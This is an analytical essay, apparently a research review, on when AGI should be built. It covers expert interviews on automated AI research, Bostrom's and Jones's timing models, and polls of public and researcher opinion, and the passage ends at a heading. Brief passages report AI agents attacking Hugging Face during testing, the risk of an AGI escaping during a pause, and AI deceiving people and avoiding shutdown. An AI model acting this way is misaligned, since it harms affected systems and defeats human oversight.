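Ideas may be the hardest part of AI research to automate. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* identifies poor performance on open-ended research as an unresolved bottleneck, but allows that AI might improve itself without overcoming it. This may be changing. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage.

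Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about automated AI research in August and September 2025, before most of these figures existed. Twenty considered it one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, researchers raised the worry that it would make every other AI risk worse, and in 17 they feared that development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it.

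Field and colleagues invited 182 people, looking for researchers who had published on self-improving AI, attended workshops on related subjects or been recommended by someone already interviewed. The interviewees were therefore not a representative sample of the field. People who don't take the subject seriously were probably also less likely to agree to an hour-long interview.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought there was a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Company researchers explained the disagreement by saying they had watched progress firsthand and seen earlier objections fail. Sceptics replied that companies that need to please investors have a reason to exaggerate. Both explanations could be true, but neither shows which group is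 right about automation.

The doubters generally expected self-improvement to slow down. Few thought it was impossible, and only two of the 25 clearly dismissed it. Researchers mentioned limited computing power in 11 interviews and limited data in five. In 15 interviews they distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected AI to find the first harder. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both.

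Half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected that companies with AI that could do this research would keep it for internal use. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25.) If companies do so, the public might not find out about a sharp acceleration until it is well under way.

People who expect an explosion should generally want more time before it starts, and Pachocki does. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki warned in September of growing dangers as AI progress accelerates, and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

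Automated research could also greatly shorten the delay needed to solve alignment before AGI is built. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI needs four more years of research and alignment needs ten. Researchers would need a six-year delay to finish alignment first. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, AGI would take about ten months and alignment two years, so a delay of about fourteen months would be enough. Governments would have to arrange the delay very quickly, though, and automation wouldn't help if it sped up capabilities research much more than alignment research.

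The same belief can also make someone want to hurry. One former company researcher told Field and colleagues that whoever automates AI research first could gain permanent control over the future of AI development. A defence official who wants to beat a rival country would see that as a reason to speed up. Someone else might want this automation to start early, while chips are still scarce enough to slow it down.

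Even the researchers who considered automated research a top risk disagreed about what to do. Field and colleagues found opinion split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments if developers crossed them. One company researcher warned that AI might pass a chosen threshold without much happening, in which case the rule would have blocked useful progress needlessly. Almost everyone favoured greater transparency.

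### AGI is inevitable

Strictly, this means that somebody will build AGI whatever governments, companies and voters decide. It is a stronger claim than that AGI is likely.

The usual argument that AI development is hard to stop is that the rewards are enormous, many people know how the technology works, and it gets cheaper every year. Stopping one developer leaves the others, and even a developer that restricts work on one model can use its chips for others. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed.

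That is good evidence that a narrow restriction moves work elsewhere, but OpenAI wasn't trying to reduce the total amount of its work. A government that wanted to do that could limit chips. Societies also don't do everything that is possible. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. But there is far less money in cloning people than in AI, and countries don't fear losing a war to a neighbour that clones people.

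People who say that AGI is inevitable often mean that China will build it if the United States doesn't. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies were "very application oriented" and mostly wanted to make money. This was one person's impression in 2025, but the argument still needs some evidence that China is determined to build AGI.

Believing that AGI is inevitable makes a permanent ban look pointless, and it makes building AGI first more attractive to anyone who trusts themselves more than their rivals. But it can also be a reason to want more time to prepare before AGI arrives.

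## How an estimate of risk turns into a preferred date

Two people who agree that launching AGI today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone may still prefer different dates, with one wanting to launch today and the other wanting to wait fifty years. Their preferred dates also depend on how quickly they think waiting would reduce the risk and how much they think they would lose by waiting. That loss depends on what they value, especially on whether they care about people who don't exist yet.

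### An illustration

Suppose AGI is ready to launch and will either succeed or kill everyone. The risk that it kills everyone is p0 today. Safety research reduces this risk at a rate k, so after T years it has fallen to p = p0·e^(−kT). But each year of waiting also reduces the value of success by a fraction m, perhaps because some of the people AGI would have saved have died. The numbers in this example are invented.

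If a success today is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0, launching after T years is worth e^(−mT)(1 − p) on average. Compared with that amount, waiting a little longer gains kp a year, because success becomes more likely, and loses m(1 − p) a year, because success becomes less valuable. So waiting pays as long as kp is greater than m(1 − p), which is the same as

p > m/(k + m).

The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to m/(k + m), or immediately if it is already lower.

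| Risk today (p0) | Rate at which risk falls (k) | Loss from a year's wait (m) | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 9.1% | 8 years |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1% | 53 years |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 33% | None |
| 40% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 9.1% | 15 years |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1% | 39 years |

A loss of 1% a year is about right for someone who cares only about people now alive, since a little under 1% of them die each year. A loss of 0.01% might suit someone who cares mostly about future generations, because that person loses little by waiting except for a small chance each year that something else wipes out humanity first. Their preferred dates for AGI are 45 years apart, although they agree about the risk and how fast research reduces it. In the last two rows, the person who puts the risk at 5% wants to wait longer than the person who puts it at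 40%.

Slow progress in safety research can be a reason to build AGI sooner. In the third row, risk falls by only about 2% a year, which isn't enough to make up for what people lose by waiting. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because the work is soon finished. If k were 1 in the first row, risk would fall by nearly two-thirds each year and the best wait would be three years.

### Bostrom's calculation

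Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, made a more detailed calculation of this kind for people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, in which a patient may die on the operating table but will soon die anyway without the operation. (He doesn't distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence.)

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would let them stay as healthy as 20-year-olds in rich countries. About 0.07% of people die each year at that age, so someone who never aged could expect to live about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, a launch with risk *x* increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

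When people can wait, the best date depends heavily on how they value those extra years. The table gives some of Bostrom's results, assuming safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year.

| How people value their lives | Best wait if the risk today is 20% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Each later year counts 3% less than the year before | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
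| The same, and life after AGI is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, and extra years matter less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The 3% discount makes a large difference because most of the 1,400 years are far away. By Bostrom's formulas, it cuts the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice from 97% to about 44%, assuming no improvement in the quality of life. The 97% figure therefore applies only if people value a year of life in the year 3000 as much as next year.

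Another assumption overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, about three times the real rate, although most people alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. With a death rate of 1%, still higher than today's, his formula lengthens the wait in the first row from eight months to more than eight years.

Bostrom also points out that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want AGI earlier than people who are comfortable and healthy. If the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, his simplest formula implies that someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with eighty years left about fifteen years. He suggests that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore aim for an earlier date.

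### A short pause at the end

Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly, then pausing briefly before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can examine the real system and use it to help them. In most of his examples, research after that point cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, then 5% or 10% for five years, and 2% after that.

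In one example, AGI is five years away, the risk of launching it is 50% today, and research cuts that risk by only 5% a year until AGI arrives. The best pause between building AGI and launching it is then about 16 months. If people could also build AGI sooner, they would do best to build it immediately and launch it 16 months later.

That pause ends exactly when the fast progress ends, and most of the other pauses in Bostrom's examples end at one of the points where he assumed that progress slows. So his models show why a late pause is useful if research speeds up at that stage, but they aren't evidence that it will speed up, or of how long the speedup would last. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a different model, in which knowledge about safety can become outdated as AI improves. In that model, postponing a pause helps only if stronger AI makes safety research more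 productive and knowledge gained earlier would have lost some of its value. Even then, developers go without that knowledge in the meantime.

Bostrom's model also puts all the risk of AI catastrophe at the moment of launch. But an AGI could escape while its developers were pausing to study it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still being tested. That risk would make a late pause more dangerous than it looks in his tables. He does consider that the world may become more dangerous around this time, but he treats this as a higher death rate, which shortens the best pause.

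Nobody will know the exact risk of a launch. In another version of the model, researchers learn about it from tests, and a system with a 30% risk fails each test 30% of the time. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results, so nobody can name the date in advance. In one of Bostrom's examples, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and reduces the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly increases the risk. Someone who wants AGI only after it passes a safety test, like the civil engineer who answered Field's survey, already thinks roughly this way.

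Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might think it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could push AI development into military laboratories, and enforcing a worldwide ban might require something close to a totalitarian state. He finds it more attractive for the leading developer to pause and use its lead for safety work. That pause would end by itself when a rival caught up, but he thinks the lead is only a few months. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

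All these dates assume that one decision-maker chooses for everybody. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival countries, and the level of risk above which a country does best to pause depends on the gap in capability between them. Private interests can also lower the standard of safety. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that people who care only about their own survival should accept more. If they would accept a risk of up to 15%, a safety technique that cuts the risk from 30% to 12% could lead them to launch a system they would otherwise not have launched.

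### People who don't exist yet

The most disputed part of Bostrom's paper is his deliberate choice to count only the interests of people now alive. Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper leaves out future generations, considers people's well-being rather than what they want, and never mentions their consent. Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

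Critics made similar objections in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. Jan Kulveit wrote that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as for the world not to end. Another user, habryka, suggested asking a politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Nearly any politician would call that a catastrophe, although nobody now alive would lose a year of life. Habryka also argued that earlier generations who reasoned in Bostrom's way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. The now-or-never formula does imply that a medieval village should have drunk a potion with a 4% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 96% chance of killing them all.

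Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider this the correct moral view. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and so worth working out separately. That's reasonable, but his dates then can't be the final answer for anyone who also cares about future generations. He also said that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. That's true, but a government can spend little on people in the year 2500 and still care whether there are any.

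People alive today can also care about humanity's future, and the model can include this. Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as the rest of their life. In the now-or-never choice, the highest risk they should accept falls only from 97% to 94%, because the 1,400 years are worth far more to them than either of those. But if they discount the future at 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk falls from 44% to 28%. The objection therefore matters much more for people who don't put an enormous value on living for centuries.

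Counting future generations directly can justify much longer delays. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, it would lose only 1% of that time by waiting ten million years, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction might justify the wait. But waiting makes sense only while it keeps reducing the risk. If research in the first row of the illustration stopped helping after five years, with the risk stuck at 12%, neither the person who loses 1% a year nor the person who loses 0.01% would have reason to wait longer, and both should either launch AGI or give it up for good.

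### Risking everything to be richer

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should take to become richer. In his first model, using AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones made up these figures for illustration. People have to decide when to stop using AI, and their income then stays at the level it has reached.

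The preferred date depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Economists measure this with a number called risk aversion. At 1, doubling a person's income helps them equally whether they are poor or rich. At 2, each doubling helps less than the last, and no amount of money can raise well-being above a ceiling.

Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they spend in a year. If each year of AI gives people 10% more to spend and a 1% chance of losing everything, they should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times their annual spending. If risk aversion is 1, they reach that point when they are 55 times as rich, which takes 40 years and carries a total risk of about one in three. If risk aversion is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If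 the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, they should stop immediately at either level of risk aversion.

Jones's second model is a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or brings lasting benefits. The table shows the highest risk of extinction at which the gamble is worth taking under this model.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth a year | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
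|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For people with a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies very little risk, but halving the death rate justifies a lot. A catastrophe would take away years of life and a success would add them, so the value of those extra years doesn't shrink the way the value of extra money does. The case for building a dangerous AGI is therefore much stronger if it cures diseases than if it only makes people rich.

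Caring more about the future can make people accept less risk from AI or much more. With unlimited wealth, a risk aversion of 2 and no medical benefit, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from about 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. But this assumes that people must accept the risk now or lose the medical benefits forever. If they could have the same benefits from a safer AGI in fifty years, someone who hardly discounts the future would lose very little by waiting. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI as long as the risk can still be lowered.

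People can also pay to lower the risk. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American. In most of the cases he considers, this would justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even for people who don't care about future generations. More spending could change the best launch date. In the illustration, raising k from 0.02 to 0.1 moves that date from now to eight years from now, because waiting reduces the risk more.

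### What "never" requires

Suppose that a successful AGI is worth V, life without AGI is worth W, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. If *q* is the lowest risk that anyone could ever achieve, launching at that risk is worth (1 − *q*)V. Never building AGI is better when W is greater than this, or

*q* > 1 − W/V.

Bostrom's 97% limit and the limits in Jones's table come from versions of this formula. For Bostrom, W/V is 40/1,400. Someone who thinks life without AGI would be 90% as good as life with it should choose "never" if the risk can't be brought below 10%. Someone who thinks even a perfectly obedient AGI would make life worse, perhaps by leaving people with nothing useful to do, should choose "never" however low the risk, because for them W is greater than V.

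People can therefore conclude that AGI should never be built for different reasons. Yampolskiy thinks the lowest achievable risk is close to 100%, and at that level nearly everyone would reject AGI unless they thought life without it would be close to worthless. Another person might expect engineers to get the risk down to 5% and still oppose building it, because they like the world roughly as it is.

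A catastrophe could also be worse than extinction. One commenter on Bostrom's paper worried that a few powerful people would control AGI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failure is worth −F instead of nothing, never building is the better choice when *q* exceeds (V − W)/(V + F). If W is half of V, this limit is 50% when failure means extinction, but only 25% when failure is as bad as success is good.

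The formula uses the lowest risk anyone could achieve, which may be far below today's. If life without AGI is 90% as good as life with it and the risk is 20% now, launching today is worse than never launching. But if research reduces the risk at the rate in the first row of the illustration, the risk falls to 10% in about seven years, and launching after that is better than never launching. Someone who would choose "never" over "now" might therefore want AGI in the 2030s.

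AGI could also end up never being built without anyone choosing that outcome. Bostrom notes that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades. When those decades have passed, a new group in the same position can make the same decision.

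## What the public says

Very few Americans tell pollsters that they want AGI as fast as possible, and most think AI is already moving too fast. How many want it stopped is harder to establish, because the number depends heavily on what other answers pollsters offer. Most of the polls are about AI in general rather than AGI specifically.

### Too fast

Labow reports that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 US adults about the pace of AI in late September 2026. Pew Research Center asked a similar question in February, and YouGov (2026) asked another in a poll with The Economist at the end of May. The AP-NORC figures in the table come from Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

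| Poll | Fieldwork (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those who chose one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

The polls agree less than the first column of results suggests. In Pew's poll 16% said they weren't sure, and about 12% of YouGov's respondents chose none of the three answers, but in the AP-NORC poll nearly everyone chose one. Opinion may have softened over the summer, or people with no firm view may say "about right" when a poll gives them no way to say they're unsure. The second seems more likely, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and that is unlikely to have made people less worried.

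Differences of a few points between polls mean very little. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives 71% for another Economist/YouGov poll in May, only weeks before the one in the table.

AP-NORC's margin of sampling error is 2.9 percentage points, which means that about 19 out of 20 samples drawn this way should give a result within 2.9 points of the one from asking every adult in the country. A simple random sample of the same size, 2,140 people, would have a margin of 2.1 points. AP-NORC's margin is wider partly because pollsters count some respondents more than others to match the population, which makes the sample about as informative as a smaller one. Bryson Gillette also weighted its sample of 2,000, but its margin of 2.2 points is for an unweighted sample, so the real margin is probably wider.

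Nobody can calculate a margin of error for a poll that anyone can answer, such as those the science news site Live Science runs for its readers. People who click on an article about AI and vote on whether to stop it probably care more about the subject than most people do. Even a huge number of votes doesn't correct for this. In 1936 the magazine *The Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to a postal poll and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who won 46 of the 48 states.

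Even a perfect sample would leave it unclear which AI people have in mind. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was jobs, including his own, and that he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway all day. (He also brought up *The Terminator*.)

### Slow down or stop

When pollsters offer a slowdown as well as a halt, more people choose the slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) gave US adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Of those polled, 47% chose slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated.

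A Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, also in September, seems to show more support for stopping. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause. The opposing answer was to continue building powerful AI because of its potential benefits. People who wanted a slowdown probably had to pick whichever answer was closer to their view, which may explain much of the gap between 48% and 30%.

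About two-thirds of the people in Politico's poll thought there was at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. So nearly a fifth of them, at least, saw such a chance but didn't back a pause. They may think that a pause wouldn't work or that the benefits are worth the risk. Some may also use "moderate chance" much more loosely than a researcher would, since the poll didn't attach a number to it.

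Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found more support for a pause. Between 30 July and 4 August 2025, Verasight asked 1,509 US adults about temporarily pausing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. 67% were in favour, though only 36% strongly, while 16% were opposed and 17% unsure. This is one of the few polls about something close to AGI, but the question makes it easy to say yes. It begins by attributing the idea to "some experts" and doesn't mention that others disagree or that a pause might delay medical treatments. The condition for ending the pause is also fairly mild, because Congress could pass stronger regulations long before anybody knew how to control AGI.

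Poll questions that combine several policies are even harder to interpret. In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill from Sanders and Casar, which combines a pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, more than two-thirds agreed with the proposal. A voter who wanted the pause but had doubts about the ban might well have supported the whole bill.

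Safety rules are more popular than any kind of halt. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% opposed it. Support was nine points higher than the combined share who chose slowing down or stopping, so some people would accept slower development to make AI safer but don't want it for its own sake. This fits the AI Policy Institute's June result, in which likely voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban. Perhaps many of the people who tell pollsters they support a pause would settle for rules.

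### Expert-level and superhuman AI

The best evidence of public opinion on AGI itself comes from Bryson Gillette's poll of 29 September to 5 October 2025, because the pollster described the technology before asking what should happen to it. Bryson Gillette ran the poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, so the institute's summary of the answers needs checking against the full report.

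| How the technology should be developed | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe | 40% | 34% |
| Views the pollster classed as "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The same people answered about both kinds of AI, so the table shows how much their answers depend on the definition. Almost twice as many chose "never" for superhuman AI as for expert-level AI, which is closer to what most people mean by AGI. In both cases, 5% wanted development as quickly as possible.

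The first two rows for superhuman AI add up to the institute's 64%, but its summary also uses that figure in two other ways. One sentence applies it only to people who would wait for scientific agreement on safety, and mentions those who would never build superhuman AI as if they were not already counted in the 64%. The second use is a result from a different question, about an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

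The 5% also needs care. The summary describes it as the share who support the status quo of fast, unregulated development. But roughly another 12% would leave expert-level AI to normal business processes, and that is arguably a better description of the status quo. (The full report's executive summary puts the two groups together at just under one in ten, which contradicts the 17% it gives later.)

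Unrestricted development also got more support when respondents rated several approaches one at a time. Among the 15% of respondents who knew least about what AI can do, 39% supported it, so supporters in that group alone make up nearly 6% of the sample. Respondents could support approaches that conflict, since they rated each one separately. 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% supported both. More than half of the respondents who work in AI supported unrestricted development, and at least as many of them supported heavy regulation.

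Something similar probably happens when pollsters ask about a ban without offering a conditional one. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, 63% of US adults supported banning AI smarter than humans. That is about twice the share who said "never" to Bryson Gillette, and close to the 64% who said "never" or "only after confirmation". Many people who support a "ban" may therefore want one that ends when developers can show the technology is safe.

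The poll also tests how far the public accepts the argument that people will die if AGI is delayed. In it, 83% of respondents said curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, more than for any other benefit. Yet 57% wanted expert-level AI never built, or not built until people could control it. At least 40% must have held both views, so they accept cures as a reason to build it but don't think this settles when to build it.

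Respondents were less persuaded by the prospect of very long lives. Only 58% thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 22% thought it was a bad one. Bostrom's calculation gives most weight to centuries of extra life, which a fair number of people apparently don't want, or don't want from AI.

### Wording, and the mention of China

Some changes in wording make little difference. In spring 2023, pollsters tried several versions of a question about the six-month pause proposed in that year's open letter, and support stayed between 58% and 61%. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* also compares a question with a more detailed version, and concludes that the public clearly supports slowing AI down.

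Polls give little sign that mentioning China makes people want faster AI development. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports on a poll that did not cite competition with China as a reason for speed, in which 77% said that businesses should get AI right even if progress is slower and 23% preferred rapid progress. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports on a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters that cited staying ahead of countries like China as a reason for speed. Eight in ten still chose a careful approach, and two in ten chose rapid progress.

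These were separate polls, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect of mentioning China. A proper experiment would randomly assign people to one of two questions that differ only in whether they mention China.

The wording of both questions also favored caution, since hardly anyone wants companies to get AI wrong. A Fox poll reported in early February 2026 asked more plainly about the use of AI. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) reports that six in ten answered "too quickly" and one in three "about the right pace". So perhaps a fifth of voters are happy with the present pace but will choose "careful" when a poll offers it.

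Voters in the Fox poll could choose a careful approach while assuming that the United States would stay ahead of China anyway. An AI Policy Institute poll from June 2024 has the same problem. Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* reports that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans in that poll chose a "careful controlled approach" over moving quickly to build the most powerful systems. Asking whether the United States should slow down even if China doesn't would be a harder test of the race argument.

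Americans are more divided about cooperating with other countries, which most plans for a worldwide slowdown require. When Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters between 15 and 18 May, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act alone. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone. But in the September AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government's AI policy, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

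### Party, age and knowledge

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want AI to slow down, but the gap varies a lot. At the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was moving too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll four months later, the figures were 76% and 54%. Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax between the two polls, and some Republicans may have come to agree with him, but two polls with different wording can't establish that.

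Democrats and Republicans have changed places on the related question of whether AI will act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that it would, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%, while confidence overall hardly changed. The technology was the same for both parties, so people were probably judging it partly by who was in power.

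Democrats and Republicans differ less about what to do. In August, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. In Politico's poll, 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 favoured a pause. Among Trump voters, 44% favoured a pause and 40% wanted to carry on. Labow reports that 23% of people trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither.

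The evidence on age is mixed. Among adults under 45, 28% told YouGov that the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. But in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 expressed more concern than people over 60. Young adults may be more divided. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 39% of those who would let superhuman AI go ahead through normal business or as fast as possible were aged 18 to 34, and two-thirds were male.

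Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge with 16 questions about what AI can already do. Of those who answered at least 12 correctly, 72% wanted superhuman AI to be built only once it's safe, or never, compared with 49% of those who got seven or fewer right. But the correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down. People who worry about AI are more likely to get those right, so the test partly measures worry. By contrast, people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were overrepresented among those ready to let development continue.

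### Changes since 2018

Americans were much less hostile to AGI before chatbots became popular. The Center for the Governance of AI (2019) surveyed 2,000 US adults between 6 and 14 June 2018. When asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, 31% supported developing them and 27% were opposed. The rest were neutral or didn't know. Unlike Bryson Gillette's survey, this one didn't offer the option of waiting until the technology was safe, so the two can't be compared directly.

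More recent changes are easier to measure because some pollsters have repeated their questions, although those questions are about AI in general. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 53% in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll. Nearly all of that rise happened by March, before the attack on Hugging Face and the public quarrel over slowing down. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) also found that the share who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

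Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes a similar turn in a survey by Bentley University and Gallup. In 2026, nearly four in ten adults thought AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, after two years of improving attitudes. Nearly half of adults under 30 held this view.

### Outside the United States

Most polls about when to build AGI are American. A British poll in January 2025 for the campaign group ControlAI found that 60% of adults supported outlawing AI smarter than humans. That is close to the American figure of 63% from 2023, and the question had the same weakness, since it offered no separate answer for people who wanted a temporary ban.

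People in China seem much more positive about ordinary AI than people in the United States. In spring 2024 the polling firm Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveyed people online, and warns that its respondents in China are more urban, educated and well-off than the general population. The question was also about existing products, and people who like those may still not want anyone to build AGI.

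## What AI researchers and AI company staff say

No large survey of AI researchers has found a majority in favour of either maximum speed or a halt. Researchers disagree a good deal about the options in between, and their answers depend on the recruitment method and the wording of the questions. The evidence is also getting old. The latest large survey with a question about speed ended in July 2024, before companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

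### How fast they want AI to go

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers which rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, and the answers varied widely. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, gives the full distribution in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of 675 researchers |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
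| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

In total, 38% preferred faster progress and 35% preferred slower, a difference of about 25 people that could easily be due to chance. But more than three times as many chose "much faster" as "much slower". AI Impacts kept the survey short by showing many of its questions to a random selection of respondents, so the 675 of 2,778 who answered this one should be fairly typical of the rest.

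"Current speed" meant the pace of AI progress in autumn 2023. If progress has accelerated since then, as METR's figures for Anthropic suggest, some who chose that answer would now need a slowdown to get the pace they wanted. The question was also about what would make people optimistic, and a researcher could think slower progress would be better for humanity while opposing every law that might slow it.

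In June and July 2024, the UCL team asked researchers whether they agreed with a blunter statement, "AI should be developed as quickly as possible." According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 29% agreed and 40% disagreed. Those who think AGI is inevitable were more likely to agree. The 40% don't necessarily favour slowing down, since they could include people who like the present pace as well as people who would accept a month's delay for better testing or who want a permanent ban.

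Agreement is a little more informative, but the statement doesn't mention any possible downsides of speed. It's also about AI in general, and the scientists from other fields in UCL's sample may have been thinking of their own research tools.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked about AGI itself in a smaller survey of 475 people, part of a study of the field that ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025. O’Donovan and colleagues report that 77% prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. The 23% is perhaps more surprising, since hardly anyone wants an unacceptable balance.

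The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% of AAAI's respondents opposed pausing AGI research until safety mechanisms are in place. If everyone answered both questions, at least 47% both prioritized an acceptable balance of risks and benefits and opposed a pause.

The 70% may combine two opinions, however. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the majority as people who either don't support a halt or think nobody could enforce one, and some of the second group might support an enforceable halt. Others may have seen no urgency, since 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. A larger majority of AAAI's respondents, 82%, wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop.

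Newer figures are hard to find. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and they don't seem to have appeared since. UCL and AAAI don't seem to have repeated theirs. So there seems to be no survey data on how AI researchers in general reacted to the attack on Hugging Face or to Amodei's call for a slowdown.

### A 3% worry and a 5% chance

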